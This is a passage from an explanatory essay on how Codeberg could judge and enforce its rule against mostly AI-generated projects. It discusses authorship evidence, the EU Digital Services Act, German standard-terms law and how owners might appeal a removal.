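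For newer code, a gradual commit history is some evidence that people wrote it, because they often try an approach, abandon it, return to it and fix the same bug twice. But agents also make mistakes and correct them, and an owner can tell an agent to commit in small steps. A history that starts with a single huge commit doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Drafts can fill that gap. They might include backups, earlier versions on another computer, paper sketches or emails in which the owner asked a friend about a problem. They are more convincing if they existed before the accusation and somebody else has a copy, since an LLM can produce plausible drafts. Most programmers don't keep their drafts, so not having them should not count against anyone. A moderator should accept a small sample, because private notes and old backups may contain passwords or other people's messages.

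The owner could also explain the code. A moderator might ask why the accounting library rounds amounts at one point and not another, or what the owner tried before choosing the current file format. A good answer mentions reasons and failed attempts that aren't visible in the files.

Asking owners to explain their code tests their understanding better than it tests authorship. The careful solo maintainer of the backup program could explain every function, although an agent typed 95% of the code, while someone who wrote a library by hand eight years ago may remember hardly any of it. Poor answers about code from last week are somewhat suspicious, but the owner may be nervous or struggle with English. Written questions with a few days to answer would be fairer than a live interview, though they make it easier to get help from an LLM.

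An explanation is more useful when the owner admits that AI wrote the code, because evidence of careful review can still weigh against removal.

### What EU and German law require

Codeberg is free to decide what it hosts, but EU and German law restrict how it enforces its terms. No court or regulator appears to have applied these laws to the AI clause, and there seems to be no published legal opinion on it, so how they apply to Codeberg is a matter of interpretation.

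The main EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), probably covers Codeberg. The DSA applies to services normally provided for payment, and Codeberg charges its users nothing, but the European Commission has applied it to Wikipedia, which also relies on donations.

Under Article 14, a provider must state in its terms any restrictions on what users may share and describe its moderation procedures and tools. The language must be "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous". Providers must also tell users about significant changes to the terms, and Codeberg's banner about the vote probably met this duty.

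The wording of the clause is more open to challenge. The duty to be unambiguous hardly requires a percentage, since terms of use are full of words like "harassment" that need judgment. The clause also clearly covers a program that Claude wrote from start to finish. But the owner of a mixed program can't work out from it what counts towards "mostly". Codeberg's guidelines describe its actual policy better than the clause does, but they are in a blog post. Moving them into the terms would be an easy improvement.

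Article 14 also requires providers to enforce their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' rights. Deleting the image viewer without warning would probably fail this test, because the guidelines list projects like it among those unlikely to be affected. Restricting the podcast player's builds before considering removal would probably pass. Acting mainly on reports seems acceptable as long as moderators treat similar projects alike when reviewing them.

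Article 17 gives owners a right to reasons. If a host removes or hides content, or suspends an account, because of its terms, it must tell the user:

- what it has restricted and for how long
- the facts it relied on
- whether automated tools helped to find the content or make the decision
- which term the content violates, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

Exceptions include deceptive commercial spam in large volumes. A message saying only that a project "appears to be AI-generated" would not be enough. For the podcast player, Codeberg would have to cite the clause and mention the trailers, ideally with the line count. If a moderator used a detector, Codeberg would have to disclose that in the message. A request to move is probably not yet a restriction, so Article 17 would apply only once Codeberg enforced the request.

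Article 20 also requires larger platforms to run a free internal complaint system that stays open for at least six months after a decision. Discourse's *Content Moderatie* describes one in which users of the company's forum service can appeal by email within six months, and a different moderator handles the appeal if a moderator made the original decision. The DSA exempts small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. Codeberg had two part-time employees in late 2025, so it almost certainly doesn't have to offer such a system or take part in the DSA's out-of-court dispute settlement. The exemption does not cover Articles 14 and 17.

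German law also has a rule for standard terms, which one party writes in advance for many contracts. Under § 305c of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB), doubts about what such a term means count against the party that wrote it. If a program is 65% generated with its tests and 48% without them, the owner could argue that the tests must be left out. This argument works only if both readings are still reasonable after ordinary interpretation. Tests are code in the usual sense, so the owner might lose. The argument looks stronger for translation files or for edited lines that nobody can clearly assign to a person or an agent.

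Under § 307 BGB, a standard term is void if it puts the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage, and a lack of clarity can be enough. A court could find that "mostly" leaves users unable to tell what Codeberg forbids. It seems somewhat more likely to find the word as clear as the subject allows, because nobody has proposed a more precise test that moderators could apply.

The closest precedent is a July 2021 ruling on procedure by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The court held that Facebook may forbid legal posts, but that its terms on removing posts and blocking accounts were void under § 307 because they did not commit Facebook to informing users, giving reasons and reconsidering after hearing their reply. Facebook also had to notify users before blocking their accounts. The court was weighing users' rights against those of a giant commercial network, so a small nonprofit might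 get more leeway. But if Codeberg removed a project without hearing its owner, the owner's lawyer would surely cite this ruling.

Codeberg can also fall back on a very broad passage in its terms, quoted in *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), that lets it suspend any account used for activities that harm the association, "even if these activities are not explicitly listed". The title overstates this, since criticism is not the same as harm. But the passage is vaguer than "mostly", and a moderator who used it to remove a generated project would probably be in a weaker legal position than one who applied the "mostly AI-generated" clause.

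Even an owner who won in court might not keep the hosting for long, because Codeberg could probably end a free contract with no fixed term by giving reasonable notice. The law protects owners better against sudden or unexplained removal than against having to leave eventually.

### Contesting a decision

An owner who wants to contest a removal should start by checking the facts in Codeberg's message. The moderator may have credited Claude with a copied library, missed an older repository or counted a reformatting commit as new code. Both sides can verify these errors. If the count is right, the owner can still argue that the guidelines protect the project, or offer to reduce its builds, move a generated component elsewhere or rewrite part of it by hand.

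It is less clear where to send all this. Codeberg describes no appeal route on its contact page and warns that replies from its help address will take a very long time. It has a public repository for requests, with templates for things like extra storage, and allows other kinds of requests there too. It also accepts formal requests for exemptions from its license rule. Codeberg could easily add a template for AI cases, which owners could use before moving a project to the site. But a public request would publicize the accusation, so a person fighting a false one needs a private channel.

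Other small providers show that this can be simple. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* explains that users of the social network's main servers get a message stating the action taken and, where applicable, the steps needed to reverse it. *Announcing new terms of service for our servers* (2026) says Mastodon also plans to update its terms in December with information about the DSA and appeals.

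Codeberg could do something similar with its existing people. A member of the Board or Presidium who had no part in the original decision could review each appeal while the repository stayed online in read-only form. Users could still download the program, and the owner would not lose bug reports if the moderator turned out to be wrong. Reviewing hundreds of appeals this way would be too much work, but there is no sign of that many cases so far.

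An owner who gets no reasons can complain to a regulator, which in Germany is the Federal Network Agency. The agency supervises compliance with the DSA but is unlikely to decide who wrote a particular program. A civil court could decide that, probably with an expert witness, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over free hosting.

Codeberg would help other project owners most by publishing short summaries of its decisions without the projects' names. For the image viewer, it could write that a long history from before LLMs outweighs heavy use of Codex as long as people still maintain the program. Maintainers of other old projects would then know how the rule applies to them before they install a coding agent.
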